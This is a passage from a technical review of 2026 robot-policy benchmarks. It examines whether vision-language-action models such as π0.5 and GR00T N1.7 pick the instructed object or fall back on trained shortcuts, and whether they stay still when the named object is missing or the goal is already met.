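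Chen et al. and Zhang et al. agree that a policy often responds to an instruction with a familiar behaviour, then adjusts it using visual feedback. Both trace the problem to demonstrations in which the policy can produce the same action by finding the object or by remembering what to do.

Chen and colleagues describe the instruction as retrieving a family of trajectories, while Zhang and colleagues describe it as retrieving a place. These accounts are hard to distinguish using standard LIBERO demonstrations, because each instruction comes with nearly the same path to the same spot. The few runs that mixed parts of different demonstrated tasks suggest that π0.5 can also retrieve segments of a movement.

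The two groups also differ in how they account for the scene. When a policy returns to the original task, Chen and colleagues count this as the instruction triggering a familiar behaviour. More than half of their runs ended this way, but the scene explains most of those runs equally well. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two causes and find both in π0.5, which went to the named object's training location in 157 of 200 trials and to the scene's usual target in 36.

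The two groups also differ over the cases in which π0.5 does find a moved object. Chen and colleagues attribute the policy's behaviour to demonstrations that gave it too little reason to learn how the action should change with the scene. Zhang and colleagues argue from experiments inside the network that π0.5 can often locate the object, but that a second effect of the instruction overrides this ability. The behaviour alone fits both accounts, since π0.5 took the correct object in 3 of Chen and colleagues' 30 swap runs and in 14% of Zhang and colleagues' trials on the stricter count.

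It is still unclear which shortcut GR00T N1.7 takes on the Object suite. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, and Chen and colleagues used a separate GR00T checkpoint for each suite, so the Object checkpoint didn't need the instruction during training. Jiang and colleagues' target-replacement test included GR00T but didn't separate the two shortcuts.

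## Can a test be built in which only the instruction identifies the target?

Researchers built several such tests in 2026, and the results differ widely. After fine-tuning on one benchmark, π0.5 went to the instructed object among six in 82% of trials. On another, it picked the right block only slightly more often than chance. Part of the gap comes from differences in what the tests require besides choosing an object.

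### The design rule

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, state a rule for a single trial. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of goals that the robot could carry out in the scene and $g^*$ the goal that the instruction $\ell$ describes. The trial is "text-indispensable" if

$$|\mathcal{G}| \ge 2, \qquad g^* \in \mathcal{G}, \qquad \text{only } g^* \text{ matches } \ell$$

Putting several possible targets in each scene and naming one in the instruction isn't sufficient. LIBERO-Object already does this, with several groceries in each scene that could go in the basket. OpenVLA-OFT still scored 98.2% there with an empty instruction, because the same scene had always come with the same request. A policy can infer the target from the scene when that pairing holds across trials, so the test also needs a condition on the whole set of trials.

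Suppose $N$ objects stand on $N$ marked spots, and let $p$ be the spot that holds the instructed object. If every object is equally likely to be on every spot and equally likely to be requested, then

$$I(p;s) = 0, \qquad I(p;\ell) = 0, \qquad I(p;s,\ell) = \log_2 N$$

The scene $s$ shows where each object is, but only the instruction identifies which one the robot should take. The instruction doesn't give that object's location, so a policy needs both to find the target. With $N$ objects, a scene-only policy and a lookup policy that uses only the instruction would therefore both score about $1/N$. With five objects, each would lack all 2.3 bits of information needed to choose the right location.

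A designer can impose these conditions on the test trials alone or on the demonstrations too. Tests that alter LIBERO impose them on the test trials at most, because the policies have already learned from demonstrations full of confounds. The benchmarks below come with their own training data, and most involve only one basic skill, such as picking up an object. Their trials therefore differ mainly in which object is the target, so a low score is less likely to come from a harder movement.

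### Varying the places step by step

Emukpere and colleagues approached these conditions in steps, enlarging each object's region until it covered the whole table. They ran π0.5 as well as SmolVLA on the two hardest steps.

Combining their two grasp measures separates skill at grasping from choice of object. The last column below divides grasps of the instructed object by grasps of any object, and random choice would give 20%. Throughout the table, both policies were trained on 10,000 demonstrations.

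| Policy and region size | Grasped any object | Grasped the instructed object | Instructed object's share of grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 4 × 6 cm | 98% | 90% | 92% |
| SmolVLA, 8 × 12 cm | 48% | 37% | 77% |
| SmolVLA, 12 × 16 cm | 50% | 41% | 82% |
| SmolVLA, whole table | 12% | 2% | 17% |
| π0.5, 12 × 16 cm | 11% | 10% | 91% |
| π0.5, whole table | 13% | 4% | 31% |

The share is slightly too low, because a grasp of any object counts at any point in the trial, while the instructed object has to be in the gripper at the end. Even so, most grasps were of the instructed object when each object kept to its own region. Without separate regions, the share fell to 2 of 12 grasps for SmolVLA and 4 of 13 for π0.5, which chance could explain. With 100,000 demonstrations, π0.5 got 6 of 15, and random choice would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

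Emukpere and colleagues tested SmolVLA with a single object placed anywhere on the table, so it had nothing to choose between. It succeeded in 15% of trials and ended near the object in 38%. Adding a second object cut its rate of grasping either one from 24% to 4%, whereas a policy that merely confused the two would still have grasped something about as often as before. Both results count against the paper's explanation that the failures come from choice rather than skill.

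The whole-table condition satisfies the design rule, but the policies grasped objects so seldom that the results give little evidence about how they choose a target. A useful test needs a skill that the policy can still perform without the shortcuts.

### A question whose answer labels a block

*RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem with a task that most policies can physically perform. A simulated two-armed robot faces a row of lettered blocks and receives a multiple-choice question, for example 27 minus 17 with the options 4, 10, 11 and 14. The robot must put the block with the correct letter in a grey answer zone. The positions of the blocks and the letter of the correct answer change from trial to trial.

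The questions cover simple arithmetic (Math), school word problems (HardMath) and general knowledge (General). Each kind has a four-option and a ten-option version. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned nine VLAs for each suite and ran 500 trials with questions not in the training data.

The grasp rate (GSR) is the share of trials in which the robot grasps any block, and the task rate (TSR) is the share in which it succeeds with the right one. A third score corrects for both missed grasps and lucky guesses among $N$ options:

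$$\mathrm{nSG} = \frac{\mathrm{TSR}/\mathrm{GSR} - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

In the four-option arithmetic suite, π0.5 grasped a block in 98.0% of trials and succeeded in 32.8%. The right block therefore made up 0.328/0.980 = 33.5% of its grasps, and

$$\mathrm{nSG} = \frac{0.335 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.113$$

A score of 0 means random choice, and 1 means every grasp was of the right block. π0.5 was therefore about 11% of the way from random to perfect choice. The table gives the grasp rate, task rate and nSG, all in per cent, for four of the nine policies.

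| Suite | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 4 options | 98.0 / 32.8 / 11.3 | 91.0 / 13.0 / −14.3 | 96.6 / 13.8 / −14.3 | 97.0 / 10.3 / −19.2 |
| Math, 10 options | 100.0 / 12.0 / 2.2 | 100.0 / 5.4 / −5.1 | 97.6 / 3.4 / −7.2 | 92.3 / 3.5 / −6.9 |
| HardMath, 4 options | 100.0 / 25.8 / 1.1 | 100.0 / 25.8 / 1.1 | 99.2 / 18.4 / −8.6 | 100.0 / 20.5 / −6.0 |
| HardMath, 10 options | 100.0 / 16.2 / 6.9 | 100.0 / 6.6 / −3.8 | 98.0 / 9.2 / −0.7 | 83.1 / 7.6 / −0.9 |
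| General, 4 options | 100.0 / 24.2 / −1.1 | 99.4 / 18.0 / −9.2 | 98.2 / 23.4 / −1.6 | 87.5 / 16.7 / −7.9 |
| General, 10 options | 100.0 / 19.6 / 10.7 | 100.0 / 7.6 / −2.7 | 99.2 / 7.4 / −2.8 | 100.0 / 8.0 / −2.2 |

Averaged over the six suites, the nine policies' nSG ranged from −19.4% to 5.2% and was negative for six policies. π0.5 had the highest average, but its results don't form a sensible pattern. On general knowledge, it beat chance with ten options but not with four, although both versions draw on the same pool of questions.

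The negative scores may result from how success is scored. If the right answers are spread evenly over the blocks, a policy that always takes the red one is still right a quarter of the time, so ignoring the question shouldn't lead to scores far below chance. Yu and colleagues define task success in one place as grasping the right block and in another as delivering it to the answer zone. In their error analysis, they treat a misplaced block as a failed trial, which suggests that success requires delivery. If so, a policy that chose at random and sometimes dropped the right block would score below zero.

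QwenGR00T, one of the nine, misplaced the block in 4.1% of the arithmetic trials that failed after a grasp. If that figure holds for the four-option suite, counting those trials as correct choices raises its share of right picks from 19.0% to 22.3%, which is compatible with guessing. More such cases may be counted as wrong choices in the other policies' scores. The negative values therefore show that these policies choose badly, but not that they avoid the right answer.

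A policy can also fail here because it can't do the sum. When Yu and colleagues replaced the blocks with everyday objects such as toy cars and shoes, π0.5's average task rate changed only from 21.8% to 21.2%. The blocks therefore don't explain the low rate, but the robot still had to answer a question.

Better evidence comes from a version of QwenGR00T trained to write out its solution before moving, including the colour of the block to grasp. Its average task rate rose from 10.7% to 16.0%. In 89.9% of the arithmetic trials where it grasped a block but failed, the written answer was correct but the robot took a different block. In that model, at least, most of these failures came from not acting on the answer rather than from the arithmetic. For the other models, an instruction that named the right block would show how much of the failure comes from having to work out the answer.

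### InstructMove

Zhao and colleagues asked for no such reasoning. Their benchmark, InstructMove, draws on a library of 1,757 simulated household objects and has four suites:

- Pick Category has one target and five objects of other categories.
- Pick Attribute has one target and two objects of the same category that differ in colour, size, shape or material.
- Pick Spatial has two objects of the same category and a reference object, and the instruction picks one out by a relation such as "left of" or "far from".
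- Compositional Pick-Place leaves both the object and the destination open.

They fine-tuned π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and Motus, a WAM, on 100 demonstrations per task and tested each on 100 new trials per suite. The table gives percentages for "reach", meaning the gripper comes within a set distance of the instructed object, and "lift", meaning the robot picks it up. The chance levels assume that the robot goes to one of the candidates at random, so a robot that passes near several objects could exceed them by luck.

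| Policy | Category (chance 17) | Attribute (chance 33) | Spatial (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82 / 57 | 81 / 62 | 46 / 15 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76 / 17 | 76 / 7 | 50 / 1 |
| Motus | 41 / 10 | 69 / 17 | 51 / 2 |
| π0 | 34 / 4 | 44 / 5 | 36 / 2 |

GR00T N1.7 shows why the stages matter. It lifted the right object in 17% of Category trials, exactly what random choice among six would give a robot that never fumbles. But it reached the right object in 76%, so it usually chose well and then failed to pick the object up. Zhao and colleagues also combine the two stages into one score,

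$$S_{\text{pick}} = 0.5 \cdot \text{Reach} + 0.5 \cdot \text{Lift}$$

which hides this again. On Attribute, GR00T gets 0.41 and Motus 0.43, though GR00T reached the right object more often and Motus lifted it more than twice as often.

No policy scored clearly above chance on the Spatial suite. Three policies reached the right object about half the time, as they would if they identified the category and chose at random between the two candidates. This suite used a different robot arm and separately trained policies, so the spatial relation may not be the only difficulty.

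In Compositional Pick-Place, π0.5 reached the right object in 88% of trials, lifted it in 48%, and completed the whole task in 36%. No other policy completed more than 5%.

π0.5 did nearly as well with objects it hadn't trained on, reaching 74% of new objects from familiar categories and 81% of objects from new categories. In the scenes with new objects from familiar categories, Zhao and colleagues then ran a target-replacement test by naming another visible object. π0.5 reached that object in 72 of the 100 scenes, compared with 74 for the original one. It must therefore have reached both objects, each when the instruction named it, in at least 74 + 72 − 100 = 46 scenes. A policy that ignores the instruction would go to the same object in both trials.

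So a valid new description can redirect π0.5, though this rarely happened in LIBERO scenes. When the instruction gave no valid target, the robot usually still grasped something.

π0.5's mistakes suggest that it often used only part of the description. Zhao and colleagues found that in 15 of the 18 Category trials on familiar objects where π0.5 missed the target, it lifted an object that resembled the target in some way, such as a yellow lotion bottle when the instruction named a yellow lemon.

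### New scenes and familiar ones

None of InstructMove's test scenes was associated with a trained action. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested one policy both in scenes with such an association and in scenes without one. It used 14 household tasks for a simulated mobile robot, with instructions such as "Reach the largest plate from the countertop". The policy follows the design of π0.5 but has a different vision-language model, which stayed frozen while the part that outputs actions was trained from scratch.

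The held-out test has 469 trials with new layouts and new instructions. The other test has 700 trials in layouts from the training data, but each instruction names a different target from the one in the demonstration. "Soft success" counts completed trials and those in which the robot never commits to an object but comes closest to the right one.

| Outcome | New layouts | Training layouts, changed request |
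|---|---|---|
| Soft success | 41.6% | 16.1% |
| Completed task | 27.9% | 10.0% |
| Committed to a wrong target | 38.2% | 70.0% |

The policy followed instructions better in new scenes than in scenes from its training data. In one task with two storage boxes, soft success was 68.8% in new layouts and 4.0% in the training layouts, compared with 50% for random choice. The familiar layout evidently triggered the trained action.

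The 41.6% is modest. Eleven of the tasks ask the robot to reach one of several similar objects, averaging two to seven candidates per scene. Choosing a candidate at random would give roughly 32% soft success on those tasks in new layouts, and the policy got 44%. In the training layouts it got about 16%.

Comparing sizes and distances is itself hard, so Chen, Huang and colleagues trained another version that also received an image with a red dot on the target. Soft success rose to 60.3% in new layouts and 38.0% after the request was changed. Difficulty with spatial language therefore explains part of the failure. But even with the target marked, the robot committed to a wrong target in 43.9% of trials in training layouts.

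### What each kind of test controls

| Test | What it controls | What else it demands |
|---|---|---|
| New target or position in a LIBERO scene | policy, skill and scene stay as in the original benchmark | handling a combination that was absent from training |
| Multi-object picking | how far each object's place varies | finding and grasping objects anywhere on the table |
| RoboSemanticBench | the right block's place and letter | solving the question and matching the answer to a block |
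| InstructMove | number and type of alternative objects | fine-tuning on its data, and spatial relations in one suite |
| BEHAVIOR-Spatial | familiar or new layout for the same policy | comparing sizes, distances and order |

Altering an existing benchmark lets researchers test a released policy as it is. If the policy fails, they learn something about it, but they can't tell whether the same model would have learned to follow instructions from better data. They can find that out with a purpose-built benchmark. π0.5's 82% on InstructMove shows what the model can learn, but a copy fine-tuned on LIBERO may still go to the wrong object.

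The extra demands also change which models score well. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra did well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and badly on precise movements, according to Understanding Robots. The strongest specialised robot models showed the opposite pattern. A low score on RoboSemanticBench could partly reflect the same weakness on tasks that need knowledge. Yu and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, gets over 85% on the word problems they used, but that doesn't show whether π0.5's own language component can solve them after robot training. When Chen, Huang and colleagues extracted that component and gave it four-option spatial questions, it scored 0.9%, with unreadable answers counted as wrong.

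### Why varied choices in training help

LIBERO-Object and InstructMove's Category suite both have six candidates per scene. When Jiang and colleagues named a new target in LIBERO-Object, π0.5 went to it in 13% of trials. In InstructMove, it reached the new target in 72%.

The training loss may explain this. A policy could fit LIBERO-Object's demonstrations without using the object's name. In InstructMove's data, any of six objects in the scene could be the target, so the instruction has to supply about 2.6 bits when the policy chooses. The layouts also vary, so the policy lowers its loss by finding the named object rather than by remembering a location.

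The test scenes also differ. A new InstructMove scene has no usual target to compete with the instruction, whereas in LIBERO with a replaced target, the instruction conflicts with a trained habit. BEHAVIOR-Spatial suggests that this difference alone matters, since the same policy, trained on the same data, did much worse in familiar layouts than in unfamiliar ones.

A smaller experiment by Chen, Huang and colleagues changed only the demonstrations. In a task with two paperback books, the target had always been on the same side. They added to each demonstration an approach that started midway between the books. In 69 trials with a changed request, wrong choices fell from 79.7% to 43.5%, though the completion rate stayed at 10.1%. The longer approach also gave the policy more footage of the scene, so weakening the link between the target and one side may not fully explain the drop in wrong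 choices.

Varied training data isn't always enough to make a policy follow the instruction. π0 trained on the same InstructMove demonstrations as π0.5 but reached the target in only 34% of Category trials, so what a model learned before fine-tuning probably matters. RoboFollow's demonstrations varied which object to choose but hardly varied the layout, and π0.5 still seemed to memorise many of the movements.

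The way a model is fine-tuned may matter just as much. After fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, π0.5 ended near the right object in only 11% of trials in Emukpere and colleagues' whole-table condition, even though object positions varied there too. Emukpere and colleagues trained only the part of the model that outputs actions, on five objects, whereas Zhao and colleagues also adapted the vision-language part and used a much wider range of objects. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of varied choices by training the same model in the same way on two sets of demonstrations that differ only in whether the target can be predicted without the instruction.

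## Does the policy hold still when the named object is absent or the goal is already met?

Current policies usually move even when they should stay still, including some that choose well among objects that are present. In the tests described so far, the robot nearly always had something to do, but here it should do nothing because the instruction names an object that isn't there, names nothing in particular, or asks for something that is already the case. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robot agents decline instructions they shouldn't carry out, calls the first case a missing referent and the last a false premise.

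This needs its own test because going to an object involves two steps, starting to move and choosing where to go:

$$P(\text{go to object } i \mid s,\ell) = P(\text{start} \mid s,\ell)\cdot P(i \mid \text{start}, s,\ell)$$

Target replacement mostly measures the second factor, which can depend strongly on the instruction even when the first stays close to 1 regardless of the instruction.

### Choosing by language and grasping regardless

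π0.5 shows this pattern on InstructMove. In the 100 scenes where Zhao and colleagues redirected it by naming another object, they also ran it with three instructions that identify no valid target. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot reached and lifted an object.

| Instruction | Object that counts | Reach | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the original target | that object | 74 | 48 |
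| Names another visible object | that object | 72 | 53 |
| Says only "object" | any object | 100 | 66 |
| Empty | any object | 100 | 64 |
| Names an absent object | any object | 99 | 66 |

When the instruction named an absent object, the robot still lifted something in about two-thirds of trials, the same as with no instruction.

The lift rates in the last three rows aren't comparable with those in the first two. In the last three, lifting any object counts and every trial ran for the full time, whereas trials in the first two could end once the robot had lifted its target. With six objects on the table, lifting one is better evidence of a deliberate grasp than coming close to one.

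### Which task, and whether to start

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, measured the two steps separately. They ran six policies in LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one arrangement, from 200 starting states. The random seeds stayed the same as well, so only the text differed between conditions. Each run ended in one of four ways:

- Completion: the robot completed any of the ten tasks.
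- Attempt: it touched something but completed nothing.
- Non-contact motion: it touched nothing, but the arm moved at least 5 cm.
- Non-start: it touched nothing and the arm stayed within 5 cm.

The table shows the results, in per cent, when the instruction was empty. Evo-1 is another small VLA, and Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the second GR00T model themselves.

| Policy | Completed the scene's original task | Completed any task | Did not start |
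|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.0 | 94.0 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 6.5 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Evo-1 | 5.0 | 56.5 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 3.0 | 43.5 | 0 |
| FastWAM | 2.5 | 30.5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

A policy can score low without an instruction and still complete tasks. With an empty instruction, π0.5 scored 10.2% on Goal in Fang and colleagues' runs and 9.0% in Jang and colleagues' runs. In the latter, the robot still completed some task among the ten 94% of the time, most often putting the bowl on the plate.

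SmolVLA completed almost nothing, but it didn't hold still. With an empty instruction, it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 runs. When told to "do something", it touched nothing in 153 runs, but the arm moved in all of them, typically by about 42 cm at its farthest.

When the two GR00T models were given the instruction for a different one of the ten tasks, they completed that task in 92% and 96% of runs. When given an impossible instruction, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", neither model ever held still, and they completed some real task in 61% and 73% of runs. The instruction therefore determined which trained task the robot did, but not whether it moved. A lookup policy would behave this way too, since it always retrieves the nearest training instruction, however poor the match.

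### When the named object is missing

A policy can act on a missing object for at least two reasons: it has learned where the object usually stands, or it responds to the sight of any graspable object. Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from a scene in which a policy had learned to put it in the basket. The arm went to where the bottle usually stood and closed on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm took the soup. They describe these as examples and give no rates, but the grasp at air shows that a learned location can be enough, without the robot seeing a graspable object. That explanation doesn't fit InstructMove, where the layouts vary, so the sight of any graspable object is a more likely trigger there.

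*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) keeps the LIBERO scene the same but changes the instruction to name an object or destination that isn't there. Eight VLAs still completed the original task in 32.0% to 79.0% of trials, with π0.5 at 76.8%. The original object was still on the table, so either shortcut could have led the robot to it.

Failing to complete the task isn't a refusal either. Hou and colleagues examined cases in which a policy succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with an invalid one. The invalid instructions included contradictory and physically impossible ones, as well as ones that named absent objects. In the failed runs, the gripper still moved toward the original object, covering on average 59% to 74% of the distance it had covered in the successful run. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence". They also found that the first 20 steps of the two runs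 were similar, but this is weaker evidence because both runs start from the same position and have little time to diverge.

The same problem appears on a physical robot. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four VLAs on 2,000 demonstrations, each with one grocery item beside a bin. They put a single item on the table and asked for a different one. With four items and 20 trials for each pair of requested and shown items, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 often picked up the wrong item in more than 75% of trials.

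In a larger test with 100 trials per policy, π0.5 left the item alone in at most about 40% of trials, and π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5 did so in about 10% to 15%. Even the lower rates may overstate how often the policies rejected the instruction, because a trial counted as a correct rejection whenever the robot didn't pick anything up, even if it tried and missed. These policies succeeded in at least 80% of trials when the instruction matched the item, so they may have failed in up to 20%, and missed grasps alone could explain a rejection rate of 10% to 15%.

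Vo and colleagues' own system, OBEYED-VLA, rejected about 95% of the mismatched requests. It uses a separate vision-language model to find the objects the instruction mentions and blanks out everything else before the images reach the policy. The system also succeeded in at least 80% of trials with a matching instruction, so a general failure to act doesn't explain the rejections. But the added model is probably responsible for most of the result, since the policy may have had nothing left in view to grasp.

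### When there is nothing left to do

*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested three policies on a physical tabletop arm, including MolmoAct2, a VLA not mentioned so far. Five of the benchmark's six tasks about spatial language include scenes in which the robot should stay still, either because the goal is already met or because no object fits the description. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials, except in the fifth row, which adds up the four rows above it.

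| Scene | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: the bowl already holds the requested number | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Ordinal Position: no object has the requested position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object State: no object is in the requested state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Referential Description: no object fits | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| These four together, out of 80 | 17 (21.2%) | 16 (20.0%) | 19 (23.8%) |
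| Relational Placement: the relation already holds | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| Relational Placement: the robot must correct the relation | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The combined score of 20.0% to 23.8% is misleading because nearly all the successes come from Counting. In the three tasks where no object fitted the instruction, the policies almost always moved. With 20 trials per cell, a score of 0 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

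The policies correctly stayed still in 75% to 95% of trials where the relation already held, but this is weak evidence that they recognised this. When Tien-Smith and colleagues gave them the same kind of instruction with the two objects close together but wrongly arranged, the robot corrected the arrangement in only 5% to 15% of trials (last row).

Suppose a policy stays still with probability $p$ whether or not the relation holds, and makes the right correction with probability $c$ when it does move. Its average score over the two kinds of scene is then

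$$\frac{p + (1-p)\,c}{2} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

A switched-off robot would score 50%, with 100% in one kind of scene and 0% in the other. GR00T averaged 50%, π0.5 47.5% and MolmoAct2 40%, so none did better than a policy that can't tell the two kinds of scene apart. Some failed corrections may have been clumsy movements, in which case these averages understate what the policies recognised. But the policies succeeded in 65% to 80% of ordinary placement trials with familiar combinations, so they had the basic skill. Tien-Smith and colleagues suspect that the policies tend to stay still whenever the two objects are close together.

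Counting has no matched scenes of this kind, but its other trials provide a rough comparison. With familiar combinations of count and movement, the policies succeeded in 55% to 60% of trials, so they did sometimes move when they should have. With unfamiliar combinations, they failed all 150 trials, and the robot took no action in 148 of them.

The training data may explain this. The unfamiliar trials required the robot to change the number of objects in the bowl from two to one or three. If each counting demonstration changed the number by one, a bowl with two objects appeared only when the robot had finished. A policy could have learned to stop whenever the bowl held two objects, regardless of the instructed number.

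### Can successful demonstrations teach a robot to hold still?

The usual training objective doesn't teach a policy to abstain. As Jang and colleagues point out, every training input comes with a demonstrated movement towards a reachable goal, and some teams delete the steps in which the robot doesn't move. No demonstration pairs an instruction to pick up the soup with a scene that has no soup, so the training loss doesn't depend on what the policy would do in that case. The pretrained vision-language model may be able to tell that the soup is missing, but the robot data doesn't link its absence to standing still. A policy trained this way is therefore unlikely to abstain reliably.

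A policy can also learn to hold still by copying pauses in its demonstrations, and it would then pass a test that measures only stillness. In the data for Spa-Bench, the operators often paused before moving, and in early runs some policies got stuck at the starting position. Tien-Smith and colleagues removed 42,333 idle frames from the training data for the GR00T model in the table.

Telling a policy in the prompt when not to act doesn't work well. Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the text, and none of the six policies held still in any run. The added sentence also cut SmolVLA's success rate with its normal instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. Hou and colleagues used a prompt asking the policy to check the instruction first. With this prompt, the rate at which π0-FAST completed the original task despite an invalid instruction fell by 20.8 percentage points,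 but its success rate with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points.

Adding examples of holding still is more promising, but what the policy learns depends on the examples. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on Goal demonstrations with three random seeds, replacing about 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text paired with an action command to stay put. The policies never completed a task in 1,800 runs where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". But when the instruction named an absent object, they started moving every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs, compared with 63.5% for the version trained without the holding-still examples.

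The policies could solve the added examples from the text alone, by separating sentences that look like tasks from those that don't. To teach a policy to check for the object, the examples would have to be designed like a test of target choice, so that neither the text nor the scene alone reveals the answer. For example, the table could hold only the soup or only the butter, with the instruction naming each of them equally often in both scenes. The robot should pick up the item if the instruction names it and hold still if it doesn't. Vo and colleagues partly blame the lack of such negative examples for the unwanted grasps, but they didn't test this by adding some to the training data.

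### What a fair test requires

A fair test scores both scenes where the robot should hold still and matched scenes where it should act. *VLN-NF* (2026) shows that, in robot navigation, giving an agent the option to report "not found" could cause the opposite error and make it give up too early. The policy should also have shown that it can do the task when the instruction is valid, so Hou and colleagues examined only failures that had a successful counterpart.

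Whether a policy passes can depend on how the test defines holding still. Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned policies touched nothing in 98% to 100% of the runs with empty or meaningless text, so they would pass a test that checks only for unwanted grasps. But with one of the three training seeds, the arm stayed within 5 cm in only 1% to 57% of runs, depending on the text, because small movements added up over 300 steps.

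A strict limit on movement can also unfairly penalize a robot for searching. In *VLN-NF*, the agent must explore before concluding that an object is absent. On an open table, a policy can usually see at once that the soup is missing, but in a cluttered scene it may have to move its arm and wrist camera to check behind other objects.

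## Do the failures appear on physical robots?

Policies on physical robots make the same mistakes when researchers fine-tune them on scenes that each have a usual target. Policies with broader training reportedly choose the named object much more reliably, but most of the evidence comes from the companies that built them.

### Six objects in six layouts

Jiang and colleagues repeated their target-replacement test on a physical robot with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Their six scenes contained the same six objects in different layouts, and each instruction asked the robot to put one of them in a basket. The table shows, in per cent, what happened when the instruction named an object other than the scene's original target.

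| Policy | Went to instructed object | Completed instructed task | Went to training-task object | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The results are close to those for the same two policies in LIBERO-Object, so the simulator isn't the cause of the problem. All eight percentages are consistent with 120 trials per policy, which would be four for each of the 30 ways to pair a scene with a new target. In that case, π0.5 went to the instructed object in 13 trials and to the training-task object in 97. Random choice would have picked the instructed object in about 20.

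Every scene contained the same objects, so a policy couldn't have inferred the task from which objects were present. A policy that used the scene shortcut must have inferred it from the layout. But as in the simulated version, the instruction shortcut could also explain the result.

### Twenty demonstrations against one

Fang and colleagues made the usual target less dominant. They put three possible tasks in each physical scene, then recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of the other two. The entropy of the task given the scene was therefore about 0.5 bits, compared with 1.6 bits if the three tasks had been equally common. On these demonstrations, they fine-tuned all the weights of a π0.5 checkpoint already adapted to DROID, a large dataset recorded on the same type of Franka arm.

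They ran ten trials per instruction and randomly changed the objects' positions between trials. The table combines the results of the 20 trials in each scene that used the two rarely demonstrated instructions. A robot choosing at random would go to the instructed object in about seven of those 20 trials.

| What the instruction had to distinguish | Instructed object | Training-task object | Third object |
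|---|---|---|---|
| Cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Tape, mustard and Pringles | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Identical cups in the middle, on the left and on the right | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Identical corn cans on the table, on a plate and in a bowl | 13 | 0 | 7 |

Overall, π0.5 went to the instructed object in 51 of 80 trials. It nearly always chose correctly among the three drinks cans, even though they had the same shape and required the same grasp. With the identical cups, it usually took the middle one, as most of its demonstrations did.

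π0.5 made a different error with the corn cans. When told to take one of the other cans, it never went to the training-task can, but it confused the can on the plate with the one in the bowl. Fang and colleagues attribute the errors in both spatial scenes to vision shortcuts, but a preference for the trained task can't explain this confusion. They also report grounding rates of 60% and 40% for these two instructions, but in their trial-by-trial breakdown those are the completion rates, and the robot went to the right can in 80% and 50% of trials.

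π0.5 could even pick up objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. In a scene with a familiar cup, it succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with a Rubik's Cube and 6 of 10 with a basketball, compared with 1 and 3 of 10 for the left and right cups. Still, four of the five failures with the cube were cases of taking the wrong object.

In longer tasks, π0.5 often repeated the demonstrated sequence. After training on "apple, then banana", it often put the apple on the tray first when told to start with the banana. When told to move only the apple, it frequently moved the banana as well.

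### Familiar parts in new combinations

Tien-Smith and colleagues designed Spa-Bench to test spatial language with familiar objects and movements. They recorded 200 demonstrations for each of six tasks on an SO-101, a small tabletop arm. The tasks involve an object's state (such as upside down), its relative size, its position in a row, its distance from another object, placing one object beside another, and leaving a given number of objects in a bowl. Each scene has at most five candidates.

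For each task, the researchers withheld certain pairings of a spatial concept with an object or movement. In the object-state task, for example, the training data included an instruction to move an upside-down striped cup. It also included a demonstration of moving an upside-down white cup, but the instruction was "Move a white cup into the bowl". The phrase "upside-down white cup" appeared only in the test, where the scene also contained an upright white cup.

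They then reran 20 of the new configurations per task with a direct instruction that named the target or movement and left out the spatial description. The table gives success rates in per cent. Each column is based on 120 trials per policy, except the second, which is based on 300.

| Policy | Familiar pairings | New pairings | New pairings in the rerun scenes | Direct instruction in the same scenes |
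|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 60.8 | 89.2 |
| π0.5 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 83.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 67.5 | 44.3 | 41.7 | 81.7 |

Part of the drop on new pairings comes from the counting task, in which no policy succeeded on any new pairing. Without that task, the success rates on new pairings were 62.4%, 48.8% and 53.2%, compared with roughly 69% to 77% on familiar ones.

The last two columns use the same scenes and require the same movement, so the higher scores with direct instructions show that the wording affected the robot's choice and that the robot could usually carry out the movement. This comparison doesn't test target replacement, because both instructions ask for the same object. Direct instructions may also be easier to satisfy by chance, since "a white cup" could describe either of two white cups.

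When the policies failed on new pairings, they often chose the wrong object. This was the main problem in 74 of the 79 failures involving an object's position in a row. In 75 of the 77 failures involving object state, the robot took the right kind of object but in the wrong state. In the placement task, MolmoAct2 and π0.5 mostly approached the right object but put it in the wrong place.

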